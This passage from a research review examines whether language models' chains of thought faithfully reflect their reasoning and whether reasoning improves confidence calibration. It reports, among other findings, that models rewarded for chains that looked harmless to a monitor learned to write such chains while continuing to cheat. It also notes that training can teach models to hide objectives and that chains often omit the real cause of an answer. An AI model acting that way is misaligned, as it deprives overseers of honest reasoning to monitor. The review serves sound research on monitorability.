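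Next they sampled each question 128 times and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ chains would mention the hint, counting only chains that ended in the hinted answer. With the professor's opinion and 16 chains, this chance was close to 0.9 for a Gemma model and below 0.5 for the two Llama models. With the tag or the black squares, more samples barely raised the chance. For Qwen3-32B, a larger reasoning model, more samples raised it with all three hints. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the increases as a sign that the hint was often part of the reasoning but didn't always appear in the text.

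Their last method, causal mediation analysis, measures how much of the hint's influence passes through the chain. Let $p(x, c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer given question $x$ and chain $c$, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the question with the hint and the chain the model wrote after seeing it. Then, averaging over questions,

$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)\,], \qquad \text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)\,]$$

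Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 at first. Adding the hint to the question while keeping the old chain raises it to 0.35, a direct effect of 0.25. Using the original question with the chain generated from the hinted one raises it to 0.60, an indirect effect of 0.50. The new chain therefore changes the answer more than the hint does on its own. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on every dataset, even though the chains didn't mention the professor.

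This shows that such chains often affect the answer, but not that they are accurate, because an invented argument can push a model towards an answer as effectively as a genuine one. In the terms of Barez and colleagues, these chains have some causal relevance but are incomplete, because they omit the cause that changed the answer. For Qwen3-32B with the answer-key tag, the indirect effect was negative, meaning that the new chains made the hinted answer less likely, and this is hard to reconcile with the chain being the reason for the answer.

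The language model that judged whether chains mentioned the hint was also poor, catching only 31% of the mentions. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the first two tests on chains that contained none of the hint's words, and their findings held.

Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but consider any notable degree of it dangerous. They also say that a high rate of acknowledging hints wouldn't prove chains faithful, because their other steps might be irrelevant. Both sides therefore agree that hint tests aren't enough, and recommend tests that intervene on the chain or the model.

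### Other replies

Barez and colleagues discuss several other objections to their own view. The most important is that on hard tasks a model needs the chain to reach its answer at all, so the written steps are part of the computation. If so, faithfulness should vary from task to task. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) offers some support, finding that models mentioned a hint far more often when it was an equation they had to work through than when it gave the answer directly.

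However, a model can need the tokens in a chain without needing their content. Wei and colleagues found that a row of dots didn't help their models, but according to Barez and colleagues, later researchers got models to solve new problems by adding such filler, particularly after suitable training. Other models did about as well after training on corrupted reasoning as after training on correct reasoning. Fewer tasks also require a chain now. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which leaves less text to score. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so the ability will probably keep growing.

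Another objection is that an unfaithful chain can still be useful. If a model copies a diagnosis from a similar case but justifies it with textbook medicine, a doctor can check the justification. Barez and colleagues grant this, but warn that such a justification could hide systematic errors. Monitoring doesn't need full faithfulness either, since a chain only has to reveal some sign of bad intent. Chains have exposed models that were cheating in training. But when developers rewarded models for chains that looked harmless to a monitor, the models learned to write such chains and went on cheating.

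Some researchers expect better models to close the gap. Models trained to reason do seem to acknowledge hints more often. In the study by Chua and Evans, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged them 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which was not trained this way. Young's results suggest that size alone doesn't help.

The last objection is that faithfulness is too strict a standard, because people also unknowingly give false reasons for their decisions. Barez and colleagues answer that people's reasons in critical fields can be checked against documents and other evidence, that training can teach a model to hide its objectives, and that researchers may inspect a model's internals in ways they may not inspect a person's mind. The third point is the most persuasive, though the available tools are still expensive and incomplete.

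### What a hidden hint does to confidence

Suppose a model answers A in seven of ten samples. Someone then adds a hint that points to B, and all ten samples answer B. The consistency confidence in B is 1 and the semantic entropy is 0, but none of the ten explanations mentions the hint that caused the change.

This argument is an inference from separate research on hints and on voting. Mehta (2026) comes closest to making it in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*. Mehta suggests that a model with a strong prior belief in an answer may keep reaching it through unfaithful reasoning, in which case voting would amplify the problem. But Mehta planted no hints. Mehta instead compared answers with and without a chain of thought on 100 problems, and the results varied by model.

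The chance that every chain omits the hint depends on why chains omit it. If each chain had an independent 25% chance of acknowledging the hint, all ten would omit it only about 6% of the time. Someone who read all ten would usually find an acknowledgment, though a vote counts only the answers. But omission may depend on the type of hint. In Zaman and Srivastava's sampling experiment, a question counted only if at least 32 of its 128 samples gave the hinted answer. With the answer-key tag or the black squares, the small models rarely mentioned the hint even over many samples. This is the closest thing to a direct test, and it suggests that many chains can reach the same answer while omitting the same cause.

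Good calibration wouldn't reveal that a model's chains of thought omit the reason for its answers. If the hints were always right, the model could rely on them without saying so and still be 100% confident and right 100% of the time. Confidence in each step might not reveal the omission either, because an omitted cause has no step to score.

Hidden hints can't be the only source of misleading agreement, since Althoubi found that reasoning models often repeat the same wrong answer on ordinary test questions. A user could check whether a hint is responsible by removing it and sampling again. In the example, support for B would fall from ten samples to at most three. But the user would first have to suspect that part of the prompt.

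## Whether reasoning makes confidence more accurate

The first of the five questions is the most practical, because if reasoning doesn't make a model's confidence more accurate, users could learn just as much from its confidence in a quick answer. Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly measured different kinds of confidence, so their results may not conflict as much as they seem to.

Reasoning usually makes answers more accurate, and this alone can make confidence look better calibrated. Suppose a model's confidence is always 95% and 46% of its answers are correct, so its calibration error is 0.49. If reasoning raises accuracy to 74%, the error falls to 0.21, even though confidence is still always 95% and AUROC is still 0.5. A fair test therefore has to also check whether confidence is higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones, or use questions on which reasoning barely changes accuracy.

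### Reasoning models and their counterparts

The most favourable evidence comes from *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. Two datasets contained factual questions, and the other four were the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of two hard multiple-choice tests. After reasoning, the model chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" (0 to 0.1) to "almost certain" (0.9 to 1).

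In 33 of the 36 settings, the reasoning model did better on all three measures: calibration error, Brier score and AUROC. Higher accuracy doesn't explain this. On one factual dataset, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was right less often than its counterpart GLM-4 (57% against 64%), but its calibration error was lower (0.209 against 0.246) and its AUROC was higher (0.721 against 0.643).

In the three exceptions, the non-reasoning model had the higher AUROC. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the multiple-choice format. A non-reasoning model tended to state 95% confidence when the answer it had worked out was among the options, and 85% when it had to pick the nearest one. They call this advantage unearned, though it might still be useful to someone who only wants to know which answers to check.

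The count of 33 needs a small correction because the main tables give identical figures for two reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in its reasoning mode, on all six datasets. One set is probably a copying mistake. Without Qwen3, the count is 27 of 30, which is about as favourable.

### Which parts of the chain help

Yoon and colleagues then edited the chains of one reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, to see which parts mattered. They had GPT-4.1 remove either the hedging phrases, such as "I think" and "maybe", or the passages in which the model explored alternatives and backtracked. In a third version, they cut the part where the model assessed its own confidence. The model then gave its answer and confidence again, based on the edited chain:

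| Chain | TriviaQA: calibration error / AUROC | NonambigQA: calibration error / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 / 0.782 | 0.195 / 0.749 |
| Without the assessment of confidence | 0.063 / 0.763 | 0.187 / 0.718 |
| Without hedging phrases | 0.109 / 0.837 | 0.262 / 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 / 0.734 | 0.341 / 0.728 |
| No chain | 0.150 / 0.689 | 0.359 / 0.618 |

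Both datasets consist of factual questions, and none of the edits changed accuracy by more than a percentage point. Removing the alternatives and backtracking made calibration about as bad as having no chain. Discrimination fell less, especially on NonambigQA, where chains without these steps kept most of the gain in AUROC. So exploring alternatives seems to account for nearly all of the improvement in calibration but only part of the improvement in discrimination.

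Without hedging phrases, the model became overconfident, but its confidence better separated correct answers from wrong ones. This happened because on TriviaQA it gave almost every answer a confidence of either 95% or 65%, and the 65% answers were usually wrong. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that certain other expressions in a chain made models overconfident, and that suppressing them improved calibration.

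If exploring alternatives is what helps, confidence should become more accurate as the chain goes on. Yoon and colleagues tested this by cutting chains off at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of their length, and asking for an answer and a confidence level each time. The reasoning models' calibration and discrimination improved steadily on both factual datasets, with one exception in calibration error. Non-reasoning models showed no such trend. On NonambigQA, their Brier scores were best before they had written any reasoning.

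An ordinary chain of thought may do little to make stated confidence more accurate. But non-reasoning models improved when they were given three examples of a reasoning model's chains to imitate. GLM-4's calibration error on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. Making reasoning models continue by adding "Wait" to the end of a finished chain did not reliably improve their confidence further.

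### Eleven models compared

Michael and colleagues compared 11 models, and their results also favour reasoning models, though less clearly. They devised a test, LifeEval, in which a model is told an American's sex and current age and guesses the age at which that person will die. The model also states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Life tables from the US Social Security Administration give the real probability for each guess.

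The five reasoning models had an average calibration error of 0.037, against 0.150 for the six chat models. Their guesses were only slightly more accurate (54.2% against 52.8%), so accuracy again can't explain the gap. The average correlation between stated confidence and the real probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models.

Some models may have memorized the life tables. A language model judged the responses and labeled about 71% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half of those from o3, as clearly using specific table values. Excluding every response with even weak signs of this leaves fewer than 50 for each of those three models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still has 692 responses, with a calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.084 for the best-calibrated chat model on its remaining responses.

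The larger problem is that Michael and colleagues asked every model to reason first on five of the six tasks, so they weren't comparing reasoning with no reasoning. Their labels also may not match which models reasoned at length. On a set of logic puzzles from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labeled a chat model, got 97% right, while the two Claude models, labeled reasoning models, got 42% and 45%. The Claude models had calibration errors of 0.39 and 0.33, compared with 0.04 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

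The reasoning models also had lower average calibration errors on the other tasks, but the difference was negligible on the easy ones. Most of the models tended to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. On SAT reading questions, for instance, o3 was right 98% of the time but stated an average confidence of only 76%. Llama 3.1 8B, however, was overconfident on the easy tasks as well. Reasoning makes some hard questions easy for a model, so it can turn overconfidence into underconfidence without making the model better at judging how likely its answers are to be right.

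### Longer reasoning

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, found that reasoning models became more overconfident at higher reasoning effort. They tested models from late 2024 and early 2025, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on five question-answering benchmarks. The models often stated more than 85% confidence even when they were wrong.

Mei and colleagues emphasize that confidence increased on questions the models got wrong. Any increase on those questions makes confidence less accurate, so they can't show whether confidence also rose, appropriately, on right answers. The finding still matters to users, who are most at risk from wrong answers stated confidently. It is also compatible with the results of Yoon and colleagues, since reasoning models can state their confidence more accurately than non-reasoning models even if extra reasoning doesn't improve that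 accuracy further.

Mei and colleagues gave each finished chain of reasoning back to a model and told it to look for flaws before rating the answer. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, also report that longer reasoning leads to overconfidence, but they measured how well models judge experts' confidence. They took statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, removed the experts' confidence label from each, and asked models to restore it. Gemini 2.5 Flash did this correctly 45% of the time with its best reasoning budget, and larger budgets didn't help. A model that wrongly labels a statement "high confidence" has overestimated the experts' confidence, but it may still be unsure of its own answer.

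### Calibration drift

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that reasoning improves calibration up to a point and then worsens it. In their theory, the first words of a chain commit the model to a hypothesis, and most of what follows supports it. The chain becomes more consistent as it grows, and the model's reported confidence rises with this consistency. If the first hypothesis was wrong, confidence rises but accuracy does not. They acknowledge that real models can switch hypotheses partway through a chain.

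Their experiment used 47 questions with a tempting wrong answer. One asks how many days a frog needs to escape from a 10-metre well-like climb if it gains 3 metres each day and slips back 2 each night. The answer is 8, because on the eighth day it reaches the top before it can slip, but a careless solver says 10. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, answered under four instructions that ranged from no reasoning to trying several approaches and checking the work. These are the results, with average confidence worked out from the other two figures:

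| Reasoning | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | Published calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | 0.954 | 0.493 | 0.044 |
| Light | 0.732 | 0.981 | 0.249 | 0.104 |
| Medium | 0.653 | 0.989 | 0.336 | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 0.739 | 0.984 | 0.245 | 0.015 |

Overall, these figures are evidence against the theory. Between no reasoning and heavy reasoning, accuracy rose by 0.28 and confidence by only 0.03, so the model's overconfidence halved. Only the step from light to medium reasoning fits the idea of drift, because accuracy fell while confidence rose slightly. The model was close to certain throughout, much like the hypothetical model that always reports 95% confidence.

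The published calibration errors can't be right for these responses. Calibration error is never smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy, because overconfidence in one bin can't cancel underconfidence in another. With no reasoning, that gap is 0.493, but the published error is 0.044. The claim that calibration error rises and falls with the reasoning budget depends on these figures.

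Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge other limits. Only 42% of the responses contained a usable answer and confidence level, and hedged responses are more likely to be excluded, which would exaggerate overconfidence. They tested the larger Llama model only without reasoning. Their theory may still describe some wrong answers, but the experiment gives it little support.

### The probability of the answer

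The evidence against reasoning is much stronger for token-probability confidence. In *Multiple Choice Questions*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) gave seven models more than 15,000 questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects. Each model answered each question twice, once with just a letter and once after at least three steps of reasoning. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to the letter it chose.

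Every model became more confident after reasoning, and the increase was larger for wrong answers than for right ones. Calibration error rose for five of the seven models, for example from 0.11 to 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B. It fell for GPT-4o, from 0.13 to 0.11, and for GPT-4o mini, from 0.21 to 0.18.

The two exceptions look like another effect of accuracy. Fu, Conde and colleagues repeated the analysis on questions where a model chose the same letter both times, which keeps accuracy fixed. On these questions, calibration error rose for all seven models, though only from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o.

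In one of their examples, a model was asked which of four signs is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. Its chain of thought wrongly included all four as symptoms, but the model still chose the right option. It gave that option a probability about 10 percentage points higher than when it answered directly, even though the reasoning did not support that answer.

### Three kinds of confidence on the same questions

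*The Cost of Reasoning* is the most useful study for explaining the disagreement because it measured three kinds of confidence on the same questions, while the other studies discussed so far measured at most two. It tested four vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on four datasets, giving 16 combinations of model and dataset. Each was tested with and without a chain of thought. The datasets covered pet breeds, general knowledge, visual mathematics and expert-level exam questions.

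The first kind of confidence was the probability of the answer's tokens, and the second was agreement among ten samples. The third was the probability the model gave to "yes" when judging whether its own answer was right. This self-rating resembles stated confidence, but it comes from a token probability rather than a number the model wrote.

Reasoning raised the calibration error of token probabilities in 13 of the 16 combinations but lowered the error of consistency confidence in all 16. It also usually changed which of the three measures was best calibrated, from token probabilities (best in 13 combinations without reasoning) to consistency (best in 13 with reasoning).

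Self-rating improved in 10 of the 16 combinations: all eight that involved mathematics or exam questions, but only two of the eight that involved pet breeds or general knowledge. Reasoning may help a model judge its answer mainly on problems that need to be worked out, but four datasets are too few to establish this.

The study mainly measured how well confidence ranks answers, using the prediction rejection ratio. This is 1 if every right answer gets higher confidence than every wrong one and 0 if the order is random. For token probabilities, the ratio fell after reasoning in all 16 combinations. Consistency ranked answers better after reasoning on three of the datasets, but worse for every model on pet breeds, a task where reasoning adds little. Its calibration still improved on pet breeds, so even the most reliable of the three measures can become better calibrated while ranking answers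 less well.

On the general-knowledge questions, reasoning made all four models less accurate but still improved the calibration of consistency for each of them, so the improvement isn't just a result of better answers.

The researchers also tested why token probabilities get worse, using about 3,900 general-knowledge questions on which a model named its eventual answer in its chain. They masked every mention of that answer and recalculated its probability. The ratio rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 the model had without a chain. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. Most of the decline on these questions therefore came from the model having already written its answer. Longer chains tended to go with lower confidence, so length wasn't the cause.

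### Whether the results conflict

Grouping the results by kind of confidence removes most of the apparent contradiction:

| Study | Kind of confidence | Models | Tasks | Effect of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Stated | Six reasoning models and their counterparts | Facts and multiple choice | Better in 33 of 36 settings |
| Michael and colleagues | Stated | Five reasoning and six chat models | Six, including LifeEval | Reasoning models better on average |
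| Mei and colleagues | Stated | Reasoning models at different levels of effort | Five question-answering benchmarks | More overconfident with more effort |
| Hiremath and Hiremath | Stated | Llama 3.1 8B | 47 trap questions | Less overconfident overall, but weak data |
| *The Cost of Reasoning* | Self-rating | Four vision-language models | Four image datasets | Better calibrated in 10 of 16 |
| Fu, Conde and colleagues | Token probability | Seven chat models | MMLU | Worse calibrated in 5 of 7, or 7 of 7 with the answer fixed |
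| *The Cost of Reasoning* | Token probability | Four vision-language models | Four image datasets | Worse calibrated in 13 of 16 |
| *The Cost of Reasoning* | Consistency | Four vision-language models | Four image datasets | Better calibrated in 16 of 16 |

The case against token probabilities is strong. Two studies with different models and tasks agree, and the masking test supports the explanation for it.

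The result for consistency is the most uniform, but it comes from a single study of models with at most 32 billion parameters. Althoubi found that reasoning makes wrong answers more likely to agree with each other, which is another reason for caution.

The evidence suggests that models state their confidence more accurately when they reason than when they don't, at least when they consider alternatives, but it doesn't favour longer reasoning over shorter. Reasoning models are also still overconfident. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) treats this as an unsolved problem and traces part of it to training. If a model starts out using only a narrow range of confidence values, it rarely tries others during reinforcement learning, so they are rarely rewarded. Teaching models to use a wider range before reinforcement learning improved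 both calibration and discrimination across 16 benchmarks. How well a reasoning model states its confidence may therefore depend on its training as well as its chain of thought.

One experiment could settle much of what remains uncertain. It would give the same questions to open models that can run with or without reasoning on the same weights, with reasoning budgets from zero to many thousands of tokens. At each budget, it would record all three kinds of confidence, with stated confidence as a number the model writes. *The Cost of Reasoning* comes closest, but it tested only two settings, with and without reasoning, and only on questions about images.

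The experiment would also have to measure confidence at the same point every time. *CALIBER* (2026), a training method, treats confidence before reasoning as an estimate of whether the model can solve the question, and confidence afterwards as an estimate of whether the answer it gave is right. A model could be right to put the first at 60% and the second at 95%, so a rise between them doesn't necessarily mean the model is overconfident. The experiment could separate better self-assessment from better answers by reporting AUROC as well as calibration error, and by repeating the analysis on questions where the answer never changed.

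## Whether a more certain explanation is more faithful

The second question is about confidence in the explanation rather than the answer. If a model writes nearly the same chain of thought every time it answers the same question, its explanation uncertainty is low. If such stable chains also tended to be faithful, users could test faithfulness by sampling a few chains and comparing them, without planting hints or accessing the model's internals.

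A more certain explanation might be more faithful, because a model that invents a justification for an answer could invent a different one next time, whereas accurate descriptions of a fixed procedure should come out much the same. But a model can also learn a stock justification and repeat it. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, which was false, and it would probably give the same account almost every time. Chains that differ can also all be faithful, because the model may solve the problem differently from one run to the next.

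### Measuring agreement between chains

Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, made one of the first attempts to measure explanation uncertainty. They tried three ways of doing it:

1. Ask the model how confident it is in each step of its explanation.
2. Reword the question ten times without changing its meaning, and collect a chain for each version.
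3. Keep the question the same and sample five chains with some randomness.

The second and third methods need a way to compare chains. Tanneru and colleagues used a small language model trained to judge whether one sentence entails another. Let $E(a_i, b_j)$ be 1 if step $i$ of chain $a$ and step $j$ of chain $b$ entail each other, and 0 otherwise. The agreement between two chains with $N_a$ and $N_b$ steps is

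$$A(a,b) = \frac{1}{N_a + N_b}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N_a}\max_{j} E(a_i,b_j) + \sum_{j=1}^{N_b}\max_{i} E(a_i,b_j)\right)$$

The agreement between two chains is the share of all their steps that have a match in the other chain. An explanation's score is its average agreement with the new chains. The paper calls this score "uncertainty", although a higher value means a more certain explanation.

In one of their examples, Jake has 17 peaches, 11 fewer than Steven, and the question is how many Steven has. The model's chain has three steps: Jake has 11 fewer peaches than Steven, Jake has 17, and Steven has 17 + 11 = 28. Suppose a second chain contains only the last two steps. Two of the three original steps and both new ones have a match, so the agreement is 4/5, or 0.8. If a third chain has Jake with 17 and Steven with 17 − 11 = 6, only the step about Jake's 17 peaches matches in each chain, and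 the agreement is 2/5, or 0.4. The explanation's score is the average, 0.6. The second chain lost 0.2 for leaving out a restatement of the question, so the score partly reflects how much detail each chain includes.

### The early-answering test

To measure faithfulness, Tanneru and colleagues used early answering, a test that Lanham and colleagues had introduced in 2023. It works like this:

1. Record the model's chain and final answer.
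2. Give the model the question with only the first step of the chain, and make it answer.
3. Repeat with the first two steps, then the first three, and so on.
4. Count how often these answers match the original one.

If the model gives the same answer however little of the chain it is given, the chain was probably a justification for an answer it already had. Chains therefore count as more faithful when shortening them changes the answer more often.

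In the terms of Barez and colleagues, this test measures causal relevance and provides little evidence about completeness or accuracy. A model that can add 17 and 11 without written steps will answer 28 before its chain is complete, and the test will count the chain as unfaithful even if it describes the addition correctly.

The test also tends to favour hard questions, because those are the ones a model needs its chain to answer. Chains for hard questions probably vary more, too. This could make uncertain explanations look more faithful than certain ones, whatever the real relationship.

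### What the first study found

Stated confidence was useless for judging whether a more certain explanation is more faithful, because it hardly varied. It averaged 94.46% over five datasets and two kinds of explanation, and was almost always 100%.

Agreement between chains looked more promising. Tanneru and colleagues report that it correlated positively with faithfulness on four of the five datasets. However, they measured the faithfulness of chains only for whole datasets, so each dataset supplied one point (its average agreement and its faithfulness). The result therefore means that four of the five points fitted a rising trend. This is weak evidence even if those four rose in perfect order. If agreement and faithfulness were unrelated, at least four of five points would still rise in order about 14% of the time (in 17 of the 120 possible orders).

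The datasets also differed in subject, which could affect either quantity. Three contained mathematical word problems and two tested common sense. All five data points came from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model.

They also studied explanations that list the most important words in the question, and for these, certainty correlated with faithfulness on all five datasets. But the two measures were very similar. To measure certainty, they reworded the question and checked whether the same top three words appeared in the same order. To measure faithfulness, they replaced the important words with synonyms and checked whether the synonyms appeared in the expected order. A model whose lists are stable under small changes in wording will do well on both, so some of the correlation comes from how the measures were designed.

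The paper's other main finding was that correct answers have more certain explanations. An appendix reports two statistical tests of this for each dataset and model. For GPT-3.5, none of the ten tests found a significant difference (p below 0.05) between correct and incorrect answers. For InstructGPT, four of ten did, all on mathematical problems. In 6 of the 20 tests, explanations were slightly more certain for incorrect answers. With only 100 questions per dataset, the tests could easily have missed a small effect, but they don't support a general rule.

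Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) published a revised version under the same title at AISTATS, a conference on statistics and machine learning. It adds checks with other entailment models and other levels of randomness, and these left either the scores or the overall pattern much the same. The table of statistical tests is unchanged, and the correlation for chains is still based on five data points.

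### Comparing explanations as graphs

Da, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Uncertainty of LLM Explanations*, object that comparing lists of steps ignores how the steps depend on each other. Their method turns each explanation into a graph:

1. Ask the model which sub-questions it needs to answer first. For the causes of climate change, these might concern greenhouse gases, deforestation and industry.
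2. Have it answer each one.
3. Have it connect the answers into a graph that leads from the question to a conclusion.
4. Repeat to get several graphs for the same question.
5. Measure the distance between every two graphs as the smallest total cost of turning one into the other. Swapping two steps with similar meanings costs little.
6. Take the variance of these distances as the uncertainty.

The last step is questionable because variance measures how uneven the distances are, not how large. Ten graphs that all differ equally from one another would get a lower uncertainty than ten graphs split into two groups of five identical ones. The graphs also come from a series of separate prompts, so they may have little to do with how the model would ordinarily answer the question.

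Da and colleagues used early answering too, but they compared groups of questions within a dataset, which is an improvement on one point per dataset. They drew 1,000 random groups of 20 questions, with ten explanations per question, and correlated each group's uncertainty with its faithfulness. If certain explanations are more faithful, the correlation should be negative. These are the results on GSM8K for their method and three of the four they compared it with:

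| Measure of uncertainty | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3 8B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between graphs | −0.35 | −0.22 | −0.43 | −0.14 | 0.12 |
| Agreement between steps | −0.12 | −0.40 | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.14 |
| Distance between whole explanations in meaning | −0.12 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Entailment between whole explanations | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.15 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

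According to the paper, the graph method consistently outperformed the others. It had the most negative correlation between uncertainty and faithfulness in six of ten cases, counting the five on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The strongest correlation was −0.43, which means that uncertainty accounts for about 18% of the variation in faithfulness between groups.

The differences between the rows matter more than which row is best. For the distilled DeepSeek model on GSM8K, the correlation between uncertainty and faithfulness was −0.40 with one measure of uncertainty and 0.68 with another. The model's more certain explanations were therefore more faithful with the first measure of uncertainty and much less faithful with the second. We would expect the positive values if harder questions made the chains more varied and also made the model need them more, but Da and colleagues did not test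 this.

The second row is also hard to interpret. Da and colleagues give the formula for this measure in its original form, which rises with certainty. If they did not reverse it before calculating the correlations, the negative correlations mean that more certain explanations were less faithful.

### A guarantee about the wrong property

A correlation is weak evidence about any particular explanation, so a statistical guarantee would be more useful. Li and Huai (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models for Question Answering*, provide one for medical questions. Their explanations are sets of important words from the question, not chains of thought. The method adapts conformal prediction from sets of answers to sets of words.

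1. Collect questions in which people have marked the essential words.
2. Have the model give every word an importance score from 0 to 1.
3. Keep the words that score at least $1 - \lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ keeps more words.
4. Choose the smallest $\lambda$ for which the average share of marked words left out is low enough.
5. Use the same $\lambda$ for new questions.

If $E^*$ is the set of words that people marked and $C$ is the set the method keeps, the guarantee for a new question of the same kind is

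$$\mathbb{E}\left[1 - \frac{|E^* \cap C|}{|E^*|}\right] \le \alpha$$

where the user chooses $\alpha$. To meet it, the average loss on the $n$ marked questions must be at most $\alpha - (1-\alpha)/n$. With $\alpha = 0.45$ and 100 questions, that limit is about 0.444.

Li and Huai tested the method at $\alpha = 0.45$ and $\alpha = 0.8$, and its guarantee held. In one test at 0.45, the sets left out an average of 44% of the marked words. On one dataset, the sets contained about three words on average. For a question about a knee injury, the method kept six words, including "lateral", "knee", "tackled" and "twisting", which people had also marked. A second version keeps the guarantee when synonyms replace some words in the question, but its sets are slightly larger.

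The guarantee is modest, covering only 55% of the marked words at $\alpha = 0.45$ and 20% at $\alpha = 0.8$. It also applies to the average over many questions, so a particular explanation could miss every marked word.

More importantly, the guarantee is about plausibility. The words in $E^*$ are the ones people considered essential, and nobody checked whether they affected the model's answer. Li and Huai stress that the guarantee holds however good or bad the importance scores are. A model could therefore assign its scores at random and still satisfy the guarantee, although the sets would probably have to be larger. This means that satisfying it is not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

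### When influence and faithfulness come apart

Early answering assumes that a chain which changes the answer is more faithful than one which doesn't. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, tested that assumption by measuring both properties in the same models. For influence, they tracked the probability of the final answer $a$ as they revealed the chain one step at a time:

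$$c_i = P(a \mid x, e_1, \dots, e_i)$$

The sequence $c_0, c_1, \dots, c_N$ is a confidence trajectory. A trajectory of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.90 suggests that the chain led the model to its answer, while one of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.96 suggests that the model had settled on its answer before the chain began. Measuring the trajectory is a finer version of early answering, which records only whether the answer from a truncated chain matches the final answer.

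They measured faithfulness with the planted-hint test, using a Stanford professor's opinion and an answer-key tag as hints. A chain counted as faithful only if it included the hint as a reason for the answer. The questions covered common sense, law-school logic, short mysteries and graduate-level science.

They compared instruction-tuned models, which are ordinary chat models, with reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning and with distilled models, which had learned by imitating the chains of a stronger reasoning model. In this table, the first column of results comes from questions without hints, and the other two give the range over models and two datasets, adjusted for random changes of answer:

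| Kind of model | Answer changed after the chain | Chains that acknowledged the tag | Chains that acknowledged the professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 25% | 0–1% | 1–11% |
| Reasoning | 24% | 33–72% | 40–42% |
| Distilled | 65% | 0–41% | 33–51% |

Reasoning models changed their answers about as rarely as instruction-tuned models but acknowledged hints far more often. The chains of thought of distilled models had the most influence, but the two smaller distilled models almost never acknowledged the tag.

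The same split appeared within single models. When a small distilled model omitted the hint from its chain, its confidence in the hinted answer still often rose along the chain. The chain was steering the model to that answer while giving other reasons for it. With QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, confidence in the hinted answer was high throughout, even when the model acknowledged the hint in its chain. Early answering would tend to classify the first chain as faithful and the second as unfaithful, but the hint test shows the reverse.

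The 65% figure probably overstates how much distilled models reconsider. On a common-sense test with five options per question, all three scored only 19% or 20% without a chain of thought, which is what guessing would give, so they had no real first answer to change. With a chain, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 86%. Confidence also often jumped at the last step of the chain. Lewis-Lim and colleagues take this as a sign that the whole chain was necessary, but the last step may simply have stated the answer.

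Neither problem affects the main finding, which depends on what the models wrote about the hint in their chains of thought. The earlier studies are undermined, however, because even a strong correlation between certainty and early answering would show only that more certain explanations have more influence on the answer.

### Uncertain answers and unsupported dependence

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) defines faithfulness in a third way and measures it for individual answers and steps. Under this definition, a chain is faithful if the model relies on the same earlier steps that logically support what it writes next. If an answer follows from step 3 alone but the model's probabilities also depend on step 1, the chain misrepresents what the answer depends on.

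They had a strong language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, identify the earlier steps that support each step and the answer. They then calculated the probabilities of the answer's tokens in three contexts: with the whole chain ($p_{\text{all}}$), with only the supporting steps ($p_{\text{sup}}$) and with no steps ($p_0$). Kullback–Leibler divergence, written KL, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The score is

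$$\text{unfaithfulness} = \frac{D_1}{D_1 + D_2}, \qquad D_1 = \text{KL}(p_{\text{all}} \,\|\, p_{\text{sup}}), \quad D_2 = \text{KL}(p_{\text{sup}} \,\|\, p_0)$$

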